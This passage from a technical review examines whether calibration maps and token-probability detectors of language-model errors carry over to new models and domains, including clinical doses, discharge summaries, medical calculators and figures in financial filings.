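| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.295 |
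| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 |

In the first four rows, the model stays the same and the questions change. Maps fitted on GSM8K, the easier set, reduced the ECE on GSMHard in all four cases, but maps fitted on GSMHard raised the ECE on GSM8K in three of four. This is probably because the raw scores are close to 1 on both sets, which is too high for both but much more so for GSMHard. A map fitted on GSM8K lowers confidence modestly, which helps on GSMHard but isn't nearly enough, while one fitted on GSMHard lowers it far too much for GSM8K. For example, Llama's isotonic map from GSMHard gave its GSM8K answers an average confidence of about 0.47, although 82% of them were right.

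The exception is Qwen's temperature map, which improved the ECE on GSM8K from 0.062 to 0.051. Many of Qwen's token probabilities are probably so close to 1 that even a high temperature barely changes them. An isotonic map can lower them as far as needed to fit the labels, so it fits the source domain better but can worsen calibration more in other domains.

Even the successful transfers left large errors. After applying the isotonic map fitted on GSM8K, Llama's average confidence on GSMHard was still about 0.76, but only 35% of the answers were right. The map was nearly accurate on GSM8K, so answers with the same score must have been wrong more often on GSMHard. This conditional shift occurred even though the two sets differ only in the size of the numbers in the questions, a much smaller change than moving from word problems to discharge letters.

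### Maps and detectors on another model

In the other four rows, the questions stay the same and the model changes. The worst results in the table come from applying Qwen's GSM8K maps to Llama's answers. The isotonic map added 0.458 to the ECE and the temperature map added 0.658.

The isotonic result is what we would get if every Llama answer received a confidence of 0.20. With 82.4% of the answers right, a constant 0.20 gives an ECE of 0.624 and a Brier score of 0.534, exactly the values Ma and colleagues report. This probably happens because nearly all of Qwen's scores are extremely close to 1. Llama's scores average about 0.99, which would be unusually low for Qwen, and the few Qwen answers with such scores were mostly wrong. The isotonic map therefore gives ordinary Llama answers the low confidence that fits those Qwen answers.

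The temperature map failed in a similar way. Its temperature on GSM8K was 3.90 for Qwen and 1.82 for Llama. Ma and colleagues applied the temperature to the whole vocabulary, so too high a value can push a confidence far below one half. The resulting ECE of 0.824 equals Llama's accuracy, as it would if every answer had a confidence near zero.

On GSMHard, moving maps between the models improved the ECE in both directions, and Qwen's isotonic map lowered Llama's from 0.622 to 0.095. This is the largest improvement in the table, but much of it may be luck. A map that assigns middling confidence to almost every answer will have a low ECE wherever accuracy is also middling. An ECE of 0.095 means that the average confidence was within ten percentage points of Llama's 35% accuracy. The same map gave an ECE of 0.345 on Llama's GSM8K answers.

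Trained detectors also depend on the model that supplies the probabilities. Shapiro and colleagues gave Qwen's log-probabilities to the Llama version of HALT, and Llama's to the Qwen version. The Llama version's macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540, and the Qwen version's fell from 0.627 to 0.51. Guessing randomly in proportion to the class frequencies would score 0.507, so the Qwen version did little better than random guessing.

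This experiment isolates the effect of the model unusually well because both models scored the same finished texts with the same labels, so the content and base rate stayed fixed. The detectors failed because the two models assigned different probabilities to the same words. Replacing a model, or perhaps only updating it, can therefore break a detector even if the users and documents stay the same. Shapiro and colleagues recommend training a separate detector for each model, which takes minutes on one graphics processor once there are labelled responses.

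### Detectors on another subject

HALT did much better when the model stayed the same and the type of task changed. The Llama version's macro-F1 averaged 0.685 on the four kinds of task in its training data and 0.660 on the other six, which included mathematics. A classifier that used the text instead of the probabilities dropped from 0.627 to 0.514. This is the best evidence here that patterns in token probabilities can carry over to new subjects.

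Two things weaken this result. First, Shapiro and colleagues chose the threshold and other settings on validation data that included all ten kinds of task, so the tuning drew on the new domains. The validation and test examples for the six new tasks did come from different datasets. For mathematics, for example, they used one set of word problems for validation and three others for testing. Second, the result depends on the model. In the Qwen version, the average fell from 0.678 on the four training tasks to 0.475 on the other six.

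LOS-Net also kept much of its accuracy on new kinds of question. According to figures that Shapiro and colleagues quote, training on other kinds of question lowered its AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.635 and 0.67 on HotPotQA, and from 0.77 to between 0.67 and 0.75 on questions about films. The transferred versions received 1,000 log-probabilities per token and the others 50, so these figures may understate the loss.

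Detectors that use a model's internal states can lose far more. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested a method that predicts errors from the activity of individual neurons, the units of the network. It doesn't use token probabilities, so its results are only indirectly relevant. They asked each of five models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, roughly 1,000 questions in each of six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and faults in computer code. For each question, they recorded how strongly every neuron contributed to the output. They trained a classifier for each model and domain, with a penalty that made it rely on a small subset of the neurons, and tested it on all six domains.

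The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. It fell clearly for all five models, by between 0.160 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 0.294 (Phi-3.5-mini). The classifiers had hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from, so they could easily pick up patterns specific to one domain. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed also changed many of the selected neurons. A score that only averages token probabilities involves no such selection, so its AUROC may fall less in a new domain, but it may also start lower.

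Some domains had more in common than others. Classifiers trained on law reached an average AUROC of 0.698 on science, and those trained on science reached 0.722 on law. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both subjects require structured reasoning. For a few pairs, the AUROC was well below 0.5, with a low of 0.210 for one model's code classifier on moral questions. These classifiers tended to rank wrong answers as more likely to be correct than right ones. Such reversals are an extreme form of conditional shift, although some test sets had as few as 26 answers.

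The domain names don't reliably describe what the studies tested. The finance questions asked whether a sentence was positive or negative in tone, so a result on them is weak evidence about figures in accounts. ARC-Challenge represents science in this study and common sense in Cherif's. Someone who wants to know whether a detector will transfer should look at the tasks themselves, especially whether the model has to copy, calculate or recall a number.

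### An audit of 1,176 transfers

The studies so far cover only a few combinations of source, target and model. Afrin and Shihab ran a much larger test in which language models judged other models' answers. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and wrote a number between 0 and 1 for how correct the answer was. The test therefore used written confidences rather than token probabilities, and the judges saw a reference answer, which a detector in real use would not have.

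The audit uses 40 questions from each of eight domains: mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, two kinds of yes-or-no questions, summarisation, programming and common misconceptions. In each domain, Afrin and Shihab used 24 questions to fit a map when the domain was the source and for testing when it was the target. They kept the other 16 for measuring accuracy and trying out repairs.

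With eight domains, each judge provides 8 × 7 = 56 transfers from one domain to another. Eight small judges gave 448 primary transfers, four larger ones gave 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 56. Afrin and Shihab then had a second model write new answers and repeated the test with the eight small judges, which added 448. These 1,176 transfers are not all independent evidence, because the same few hundred questions appear in many of them.

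A transfer counted as harmful if the map gave a worse Brier score in the target domain than the raw confidences did. The table shows the results for methods that used no labels from the target domain.

| Method | Average change in Brier score, primary | Harmful transfers, primary | Harmful transfers, second set of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.147 | 13% | 8% |
| Isotonic regression | −0.078 | 33% | 22% |
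| Platt scaling | −0.052 | 34% | 24% |
| Label-shift correction | +0.023 | 49% | 59% |

Platt scaling fitted on the source domain made 34% of the primary transfers worse (95% interval 18% to 48%). Temperature scaling was much safer, possibly because Platt scaling's second parameter carries the source domain's base rate into the target. The maps also had only 24 labelled examples to learn from. In about a fifth of the fits, the Platt curve was almost flat, so the map gave nearly every answer the same confidence, roughly the accuracy in the source domain.

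The label-shift correction started from the Platt map and estimated the new base rate from unlabelled scores in the target domain. It worked in simulations where only the base rate changed, but made about half of the real transfers worse. Most domain changes in the audit were therefore probably not pure label shift, although an estimate from 16 unlabelled scores would be rough even if they were.

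The average improvements are less impressive than they look, because the raw confidences were so bad that almost any adjustment making extreme values more moderate would have helped. The raw confidences had an average Brier score of 0.414, while a judge that gave 0.5 for every answer would have scored 0.25. Temperature scaling fitted on another domain lowered the average to 0.267, which is still worse than that baseline.

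Platt scaling fitted on another domain was less useful and riskier for better judges. The four larger judges started at a Brier score of 0.299. The scaling worsened this by 0.018 on average and made 55% of transfers worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the score from 0.232 to 0.284. This is only one judge, but it suggests that a calibration map fitted on a benchmark may not improve a strong model's confidences. By comparison, temperature scaling with only 16 labels from the target domain made 9% of the primary transfers worse.

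Better probabilities did not always lead to better decisions either. Afrin and Shihab also fitted a Platt map on the pooled data from all the other domains and accepted answers with confidence of at least 0.5. The map lowered many scores to below 0.5, so coverage fell from 74% to 37% and the expected cost rose. Adding a map to a working detector therefore requires resetting the threshold.

### What accuracy and unlabelled data cannot reveal

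The difference in the model's accuracy between the two domains did not reliably predict how well a map would transfer. In the primary transfers, a larger accuracy gap went with a slightly worse result for Platt scaling (correlation 0.25, 95% interval −0.09 to 0.55). On the second set of answers, the correlation was 0.09. How bad the raw confidences were in the target domain was a better predictor, but measuring that also requires labels.

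Afrin and Shihab prove that the accuracy gap cannot settle the question even with unlimited data. In their example, half of the outputs score 0.25 and half score 0.75. In the source domain, the scores are perfectly calibrated, so 25% of the first group and 75% of the second are right, and the overall accuracy is 50%. Now consider two target domains with the same scores:

| | Right among outputs scoring 0.25 | Right among outputs scoring 0.75 | Overall accuracy | Calibration error |
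|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 25% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| Target B | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0.5 |

Both targets have the same accuracy as the source, so the accuracy gap is zero. The scores remain perfect in A, but in B they are off by 0.5 in each group and rank the outputs backwards. Equal accuracy in a new domain therefore doesn't show that a model's confidence can be trusted there. A large gap is somewhat more informative. If average confidence stays the same while accuracy falls by 30 points, a map whose average confidence matched the accuracy in the source domain must now be off by at least 30 points on average.

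The second proof concerns methods that use the target domain's inputs and scores but no labels. Suppose that all outputs in the target domain have the same input and the same score, and consider two cases, one where 25% of the outputs are right and one where 75% are. A method receives the same data in both cases, so it must return the same confidence q. Its calibration error is |q − 0.25| in the first case and |q − 0.75| in the second. The two accuracies are 0.5 apart, so at least one error is 0.25 or more. The best choice is q = 0.5, which is off by 0.25 in both cases.

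Neither more unlabelled data nor a better algorithm would help. The example is artificial, but a similar problem can arise in practice. A new hospital might write a unit in a way that the model consistently misreads. The letters and token probabilities could look the same as if the model had read the unit correctly, and only a comparison with the true doses would reveal the errors.

The proof allows for methods that work without target labels, but only if they make an assumption about how the domains are related. For example, if the chance of error for any given input is the same in both domains, and the source data contain every kind of input found in the target, giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target can produce the right map. But nobody can check the first part of this assumption without target labels.

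### When transfer works

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* that transferred maps helped in every pair of domains. They used Platt scaling with five open-weight models of 7 to 31 billion parameters and three sets of questions: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA. One of their confidence signals came from token probabilities. For each question, they sampled 20 answers and took the largest group with the same meaning. They calculated the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities, averaged these means across the group, and fitted the map to the result. The table shows the average fall in ECE across the five models.

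| Map fitted on | Used on MMLU | Used on SQuAD 2.0 | Used on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.8% | 38.5% | 37.5% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 23.5% | 50.6% | 61.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 60.2% | 48.6% | 42.3% |

A map from another domain sometimes did better than one from the target domain. The TruthfulQA map reduced the ECE on MMLU by 60.2%, compared with 46.8% for MMLU's own map. Yeh and colleagues explain that this can happen when confidence in the target domain is only slightly off in one direction, so a map learned from that domain's examples doesn't make a strong correction. A map from a domain with a larger and more consistent bias can correct more strongly, as long as the errors in both domains go in the same direction.

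These percentages are based on how confident the answers sounded, not on the calibrated scores themselves. A language model reworded each answer with phrases such as "probably" to match the new confidence, and three other models then rated how confident the answer sounded. The ECE compares those ratings with the share of answers that were right. The improvement is measured against the original answers, which had a confident tone, so part of it may come simply from adding expressions of doubt. The questions also call for choices and short answers rather than calculations.

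The results on word problems fit the condition about direction well. Token probabilities were too high on both GSM8K and GSMHard, so a map that lowered them moderately helped on GSMHard. Problems arose when the correction was larger than the target needed, or when the map was applied to a model with a different range of scores. Even after a successful transfer, the confidences can be far from accurate, as with Llama's 0.76 on GSMHard.

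If a model gets a third of a difficult benchmark wrong but only 1% of the numbers in routine letters, a calibration map fitted on the benchmark would probably make its confidence in the letters much too low, and the detector would flag many correct numbers. If the letters were instead harder for the model than the benchmark, the same map would leave it overconfident, and the detector would miss errors. The developer cannot tell which will happen without labelling some of the letters.

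## Can such detectors catch wrong doses and other clinical numbers?

A search of recent preprints found no study that tuned a detector on a public benchmark and then tested it on the doses or laboratory values in real patient documents, though a medical journal may have published one. The closest work on real dosing text is a French system that turns prescription instructions into structured data. Bobkova, Zanella-Calzada and colleagues (2025), in *Structuration Automatique de la Posologie en Français*, propose passing an instruction to a language model when an older extraction program's confidence is below 0.8, but that confidence does not come from token probabilities. We therefore have to judge how a detector would do on doses from evidence on exam questions, a few hundred dose questions, discharge summaries and tests of medical calculation.

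### Exam questions with lettered answers

Token probabilities help find wrong answers in medical exams. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. They asked each model for the letter of the right answer and its confidence from 0 to 100, and scored each answer by the token probability of its letter. They could not include Claude or Gemini, whose interfaces returned no log-probabilities at the time. For each model, they chose the threshold that gave the largest gap between the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that scored above it.

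| Model | AUROC | Threshold | Right answers above it | Wrong answers above it | Accuracy above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 100% | 79% | 13% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.84 | 99% | 66% | 9.6% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 100% | 71% | 17% | 94% |
| Gemma 2-27b | 0.76 | 100% | 60% | 19% | 85% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.76 | 91% | 67% | 27% | 84% |
| Gemma 2-9b | 0.74 | 100% | 62% | 26% | 78% |
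| Llama 3.1-8b | 0.73 | 91% | 64% | 29% | 78% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.71 | 92% | 44% | 12% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 98% | 66% | 37% | 73% |

The threshold of 100% must be a rounded figure, so even a GPT-4o answer with a probability of 99% counts as doubtful. GPT-4o got about 2,245 questions right and 277 wrong. Its detector would send roughly 710 answers to a reviewer, about 240 of them wrong, and let 36 wrong answers through. That is a good result for an exam, but an error in one of every 50 accepted numbers would be far too many for doses.

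If the same rates held for 10,000 doses of which 1% were wrong, the detector would catch 87 of the 100 errors but also flag about 2,080 correct doses. A reviewer would have to check about 25 flagged doses for each error caught. The exam figures themselves probably overstate the detector's accuracy slightly, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose each threshold on the same questions they used to evaluate it.

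The confidence that the models stated in words was much less useful, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.70. But the letter's probability is better for ranking answers than for estimating their chance of being right. GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.09, hardly better than the 0.098 from giving every answer a confidence of 0.89. Gemma 2-9b's was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5.

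Bentegeac and colleagues repeated the test on 2,797 English-language questions from India, 3,413 Chinese ones from the mainland, 2,808 Chinese ones from Taiwan and 1,079 French ones. Token probabilities again ranked answers better than stated confidence did. On the mainland Chinese questions, however, AUROC was only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b, compared with 0.71 and 0.73 on the US exam. The task was still to pick a letter, so changing the language and exam was enough to remove most of these two small models' ranking ability, and recalibration could not restore it. Bentegeac and colleagues suspect that the smallest models saw too little Chinese text in training.

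An option letter is much easier to score than a dose because the model expresses its whole decision in one token, the right answer is among the listed options, and there is only one way to write it. A dose of 12.5 mg takes several tokens, may be written in several ways, and comes without a list of alternatives. Even in the exam, scoring more tokens made the ranking worse. Llama 3.1-70b's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.77 when the score was the perplexity of the whole reply, which followed a fixed template. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) describes a model that wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which it wrote as five tokens. The model was very uncertain about the first token, but the average probability was still 0.754.

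Later medical work has mostly kept to exam-style questions. *When Confidence Fails* (2026), for example, also uses the option letter's probability as its implicit measure of confidence. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Sol, a current model, gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 93.2% of its answers on one set of medical questions. Of the few answers it gave a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, only 41.1% were right. These were probably not token probabilities, because the model was using reasoning and OpenAI returns its log-probabilities only when reasoning is off. Still, the results suggest that newer models can also be badly calibrated on the doubtful answers that matter most for detection.

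### Doses in milligrams

The best evidence on actual dose figures comes from *ClashEval*, in which Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied what a model does when a document contradicts the answer it would give on its own. They took drug pages from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians, and had GPT-4o write 249 questions whose answer is a number of milligrams. They asked each question without the document, with it, and with versions in which they had multiplied the dose by factors from 0.1 to 10. Other questions concerned sports records, news, years, names and places.

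For three models, Wu and colleagues also recorded the probability of each answer the model gave without a document, based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. For the four subjects with numerical answers, the table shows the average probability and the share of answers that were right.

| Subject | GPT-4o: right | GPT-4o: probability | GPT-3.5: right | GPT-3.5: probability | Llama 3: right | Llama 3: probability |
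|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 57.8% | 0.818 | 44.6% | 0.727 | 31.7% | 0.793 |
| Olympic records | 62.8% | 0.498 | 59.2% | 0.578 | 37.7% | 0.757 |
| Years | 54.0% | 0.773 | 29.5% | 0.596 | 16.0% | 0.720 |
| News figures | 8.8% | 0.469 | 6.3% | 0.232 | 7.1% | 0.608 |

All three models were overconfident about doses, by 24 to 48 percentage points, while GPT-4o was underconfident about Olympic records, by 13 points. A calibration map fitted on GPT-4o's answers about records would therefore raise its confidence and probably worsen its overconfidence about doses, even though the model is the same and all the answers are single numbers. One possible reason for the difference is that doses cluster on round values such as 5, 10 and 20 mg, so a model can assign high confidence to a dose even when that dose is wrong. Olympic records, such as times to a hundredth of a second, don't cluster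 in this way.

These averages do not show how well the probabilities separate right doses from wrong ones, and Wu and colleagues report no AUROC for that. They did find that models adopted a document's figure less often when their own answer had a higher probability. For each 10-point increase in that probability, the share of cases in which they adopted the document's figure fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model and subject.

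The size of the alteration mattered too. In one example, GPT-4o without a document gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, although the reference answer was 30 mg. It answered 30 when given the correct document and 45 when the document was altered to 45. When the altered document gave 3 or 300, it answered 20 again. The model is thus more likely to reject a tenfold error in a source than a moderate one, but rejecting the error does not guarantee a correct dose.

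Wu and colleagues used this pattern to choose between the model's answer with a document and its answer without one. They ranked each answer's probability among those of other answers given under the same condition, and kept the answer with the higher rank. Over all six subjects, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4% on cases where the document or the model's own answer was right. But their measure of how often the model wrongly ignored a correct document also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%. The test contained many more false documents than a hospital should, so the method could do more harm than good where most records are correct.

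### Can I take another dose?

More recent work on dosing has gone back to having models answer with letters. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 230 consumer questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. Two annotators used the dosing rules on the drug labels to mark each proposed dose as allowed, forbidden or impossible to judge from the information given. The eight models tested had accuracies from 44.8% to 62.2%, compared with 49.6% for always answering that the dose is forbidden.

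In a separate test, five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters had to answer with a single letter. Across the models, the average probability of that letter ranged from 0.86 to 0.96 when the answer was right and from 0.81 to 0.95 when it was wrong. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two averages were 0.015 apart. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.331 to 0.450. The paper gives no AUROC, and probabilities can rank answers well even when the averages are close, but nothing in these results suggests that a threshold would separate safe advice from unsafe advice.

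Some of these errors involve no wrong number, so a detector that scores digits would have no wrong digit to flag. When one user asked whether it was safe to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day, GPT-4o-mini replied that it was, since the total of 4,000 mg was within the daily maximum. The arithmetic was correct, but each dose was twice the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg.

When an interface returns no token probabilities, the fallback is to ask the same question repeatedly and check whether the answers agree. That would not have solved the problem here. GPT-5.6-terra gave its most common answer in 93.6% of runs on average, but that answer was right for only 54.8% of the questions.

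### Unsupported facts in discharge summaries

In a hospital, a detector would more often have to check documents than answers to questions. In *Reverse Probing*, Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) used 100 discharge summaries written by doctors and 100 written by language models, all based on records from one Boston hospital. Two medical experts had marked every fact that the record did not support. The marked passages, which include places and drug names as well as numbers, made up 7.3% of the tokens in the doctors' summaries and 2.1% in the models'.

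Xiao and colleagues ran each finished summary through several open-weight models and computed the entropy at each token. For the two medical models they report in detail, this entropy had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.54, which is no better than guessing and sometimes slightly worse. A detector that works on a benchmark may therefore not work on patient letters. The result may be partly due to teacher forcing, since the models were scoring text that others had written. A model can also assign a low probability to a rare but correct medical term, and may assign a high one to an invented follow-up appointment.

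A comparison with the record was far more informative. Xiao and colleagues ran each summary twice, once with the hospital record in the input and once without it. One of their measures is the change in a token's log-probability:

change = log p(token, with the record) − log p(token, without the record)

If a dose of 50 mg has a probability of 0.97 with the record and 0.02 without it, the change in log probability is 3.9, which suggests that the figure came from the record. If the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.38, the change is only 0.05. The measure isn't conclusive by itself, because a very common dose might have a probability of 0.95 with the record and 0.90 without it, which is also a change of about 0.05, even if the record supports it.

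The full method therefore trains a classifier on up to several hundred such measures, many from inside the network. Its best version reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.94 for the same two medical models. Because unsupported tokens are rare, precision is a better guide than AUROC to a reviewer's workload. Precision averaged over thresholds was at most 0.60 on the doctors' summaries and 0.31 on those written by language models. Xiao and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on summaries from the same hospital, so these figures do not show how well it would work elsewhere.

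Models with medical training have no clear advantage. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fact or Guesswork?*, tested calibration on true-or-false medical statements. One medical model, MeLLaMA-13B, was fairly well calibrated at medium and high confidence, but another, Meditron-7B, was often overconfident. In the discharge summaries, the general-purpose Mistral-7B did better than BioMistral-7B, its medical counterpart. Xiao and colleagues suggest that medical training makes a model more confident about medical content in general, which hides the signals a detector uses.

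### Medical calculations

Clinicians calculate many of the numbers they use, such as estimates of a patient's kidney function or stroke risk. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can calculate them too. Wang and colleagues cleaned this benchmark for the study of error types described earlier. Each question consists of a patient description and a request for the result of one of 55 clinical calculators. The model has to find the relevant values in the description, recall the formula or scoring table, convert units where necessary and do the arithmetic.

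Most of the errors arise before the final calculation: the grader that Wang and colleagues used on Llama-3.1-8B's answers attributed only 437 of the 2,460 errors to arithmetic or rounding. Besides the formula, extraction, unit and arithmetic errors already mentioned, it counted 308 cases of missing inputs, 148 missing or misused adjustments for factors such as sex and age, and 11 rounding errors. It also counted 305 clinical misreadings, such as treating "trace ascites" (a little fluid in the abdomen) as no ascites.

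*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026), an audit, supports this view of where the difficulty lies. When each prompt included the calculator's specification, including its formula or scoring rules, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5% for the model GLM-4.6V on 1,100 cases, and from 36.0% to 85.5% for GLM-4.7 on 275. Both models could run Python code, and GLM-4.6V may have done so even without the formulas, so 51.9% may overstate its accuracy without code. With the formulas supplied, the remaining errors came mainly from extracting the wrong values and from imprecise arithmetic.

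The audit also found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators. The factor for converting a fentanyl patch to an equivalent dose of morphine was 0.13 instead of 2.4, so the result was about one-eighteenth of the correct value. A misspelt variable name removed the points for liver disease from a comorbidity score. Such faults make correct outputs look like confident errors, which matters more for detectors as models improve. Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2-Thinking the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V still got wrong with its best prompt, and GPT-5.2-Thinking solved 140. Of the other 58, 19 were due to benchmark faults, according to the audit, and 10 were ambiguous. Only half of the 58 apparent errors were probably real, so an AUROC computed from those labels would have meant little.

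*MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) made the task more realistic. It has 2,268 cases and 77 calculators. Some cases need several calculators, or use one calculator's result as the input to another, and many questions state a clinical goal without naming a calculator. When a case needed several calculators, the main difficulty moved from choosing them to extracting the right values and calculating reliably.

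All three studies of medical calculation measured accuracy but did not test whether token probabilities could reveal the errors. Someone with an open-weight model could test this with fairly little effort by recording the token probabilities of its answers to the corrected benchmark. This would give an AUROC for clinical numbers, though only on prepared cases.

### Four dosing errors

Until someone runs such a test, we can only infer which dosing errors would leave low-probability tokens. Take an invented patient, a woman of 60 who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine of 134 µmol/L, or 1.52 mg/dL. The Cockcroft–Gault equation estimates how fast her kidneys clear creatinine:

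clearance = 0.85 × (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

The factor of 0.85 applies only to women. Her clearance is 45 mL/min. If a drug's label recommends 5 mg a day, but 2.5 mg a day when clearance is below 50 mL/min, her correct dose is 2.5 mg a day.

| Error | What the model writes | Where a low probability might appear | Would the dose's digits reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slipped decimal point | 25 mg | at the 5, or at "25" if it is one token | probably |
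| Wrong unit after the dose | 2.5 g | at the unit | no |
| Wrong unit in the calculation | a clearance of 0.5 mL/min | where 134 enters the equation | probably not |
| Wrong formula, calculated correctly | 5 mg | where the 0.85 is missing | probably not |

The slipped decimal point, 25 mg instead of 2.5 mg, is the best candidate for detection. If the model has the correct dose in its input, it should give the decimal point a substantial probability after the 2. The 5 might then have a probability of only 0.55, which would show up in the minimum over the number's tokens. This could fail if 25 mg is a common dose of the drug, because the model might then give the 5 a high probability. It could also fail if the decimal point was already missing from the record, since the model might copy the 25 with high confidence. *ClashEval* suggests that models resist some tenfold errors in a source, but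 not reliably.

When a model writes the correct number with the wrong unit, the digits may all have probabilities near 1. Any low probability would be on the unit, so a detector has to include the unit in its score. It may still miss the error if the wrong unit is the more usual one. For a drug prescribed in micrograms, a model might give "mg" a higher probability than "µg" because milligrams are so common, and the dose would be a thousand times too high.

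A unit error inside the calculation is harder to detect from token probabilities. If the model enters 134 as though it were in mg/dL, it gets a clearance of 0.5 mL/min instead of 45. That is absurd for this patient, and a simple limit on plausible values would catch it. But the result follows correctly from the figures the model has just written, so its tokens may well have probabilities near 1.

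Using the wrong formula is probably the hardest of these errors to detect from token probabilities. If the model leaves out the factor of 0.85, it gets a plausible clearance of 53 and then correctly reads 5 mg from the label, so the patient receives twice the right dose. The only sign of the error might be a slightly low probability where the factor should have appeared, and there may be no sign if the model has not learned the factor. Formula errors were also the most common kind in Llama-3.1-8B's answers, so a detector based on token probabilities could miss a large share of such a model's wrong results.

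## Can such detectors catch wrong figures in financial reporting?

No published study appears to have tuned a detector on public benchmarks and then tested it on a company's filed accounts. The evidence for finance is still more direct than the evidence for doses, because one study measured token probabilities on models' own mistakes in answering questions about real filings. The probabilities ranked those answers by correctness only a little better than guessing would.

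### Copying, computing and summarising

When a model copies a figure from a filing, it can take it from the wrong row or year, or drop the word "million". *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) studies a similar task, extracting values from documents. It used the mean log-probability of each value's tokens as a confidence score. A threshold of 0.5 on this score accepted all the correct values and nearly all the wrong ones. The paper attributes extraction errors mainly to the documents, and argues that the confidence of the software that turns page images into text is a more direct sign of errors. If that software misreads an 8 as a 3, the language model may copy the 3 with a probability near 1.

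A model can copy a figure correctly and still give the wrong one, for example if it copies revenue from an annual report that the company later corrected. *Uncertainty Quantification for Financial Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, points out that an answer must also use the right document, fiscal period, unit and version. Uncertainty estimates may flag unreliable cases, but they cannot establish that the evidence behind an answer is valid.

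To compute a ratio, a model must also choose the right inputs and formula. Suppose a company has current assets of $480 million, current liabilities of $320 million and total liabilities of $600 million. Its current ratio, a measure of whether it can pay its short-term bills, is 480 / 320 = 1.5. If the model divides by total liabilities instead, it gets 0.8. As with a wrong clinical formula, the only uncertain token may come before the result, where the model chose the 600.

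Summarising differs from both tasks because the model often doesn't need to write a number. If a passage reports strong growth without giving an amount, any amount in the summary is invented, even if it looks plausible.

### Hiding figures in annual reports

A realistic test of copying and computing needs long documents and known answers. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) builds one by hiding figures in annual reports that large US companies filed in 2024. The model receives a sentence with one number removed, the sentences before and after it, and all the tables in management's discussion of the results (19 per report on average), each with its introductory sentence. It has to restore the number with its unit. The original sentence supplies the answer, so nobody has to write questions or work out solutions.

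Financial experts examined 1,124 figures from nine companies and judged that only 300 could be recovered from the text and tables supplied. For the main set, Zhang and colleagues kept a figure only if three language models all judged it recoverable, which left 2,406 figures from 453 companies. They acknowledge that this filter may have removed the hardest cases.

The table shows accuracy on the 300 figures that the experts selected. The number of figures in each group is in brackets.

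| Model | Look up one cell (212) | Compare one item across periods or categories (58) | Combine two items (22) | Combine three or more items, or several steps (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 91.4% | 95.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2% | 93.1% | 81.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 87.9% | 72.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.0% | 36.2% | 31.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.3% | 6.9% | 9.1% | 0% |

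These models are well behind current ones, and the last column contains only eight figures. Still, the error rate depends on the task, so a threshold tuned on lookups may not work for calculations from the same report.

One of the harder figures was the price that a property fund paid for a 90% interest in a venture that had bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of the centre's price. The correct answer was $20.2 million, because the venture had financed most of the purchase with a mortgage, which a model could work out from one of the tables.

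Scale errors were common in some models. Llama-3.3-70B often found the right digits but gave the wrong magnitude, such as $150 instead of $150 million. Correcting these errors alone would have raised its accuracy on the main set from 37.0% to 57.7%. A detector that scores only the digits would miss such errors, just as it would miss wrong units on doses.

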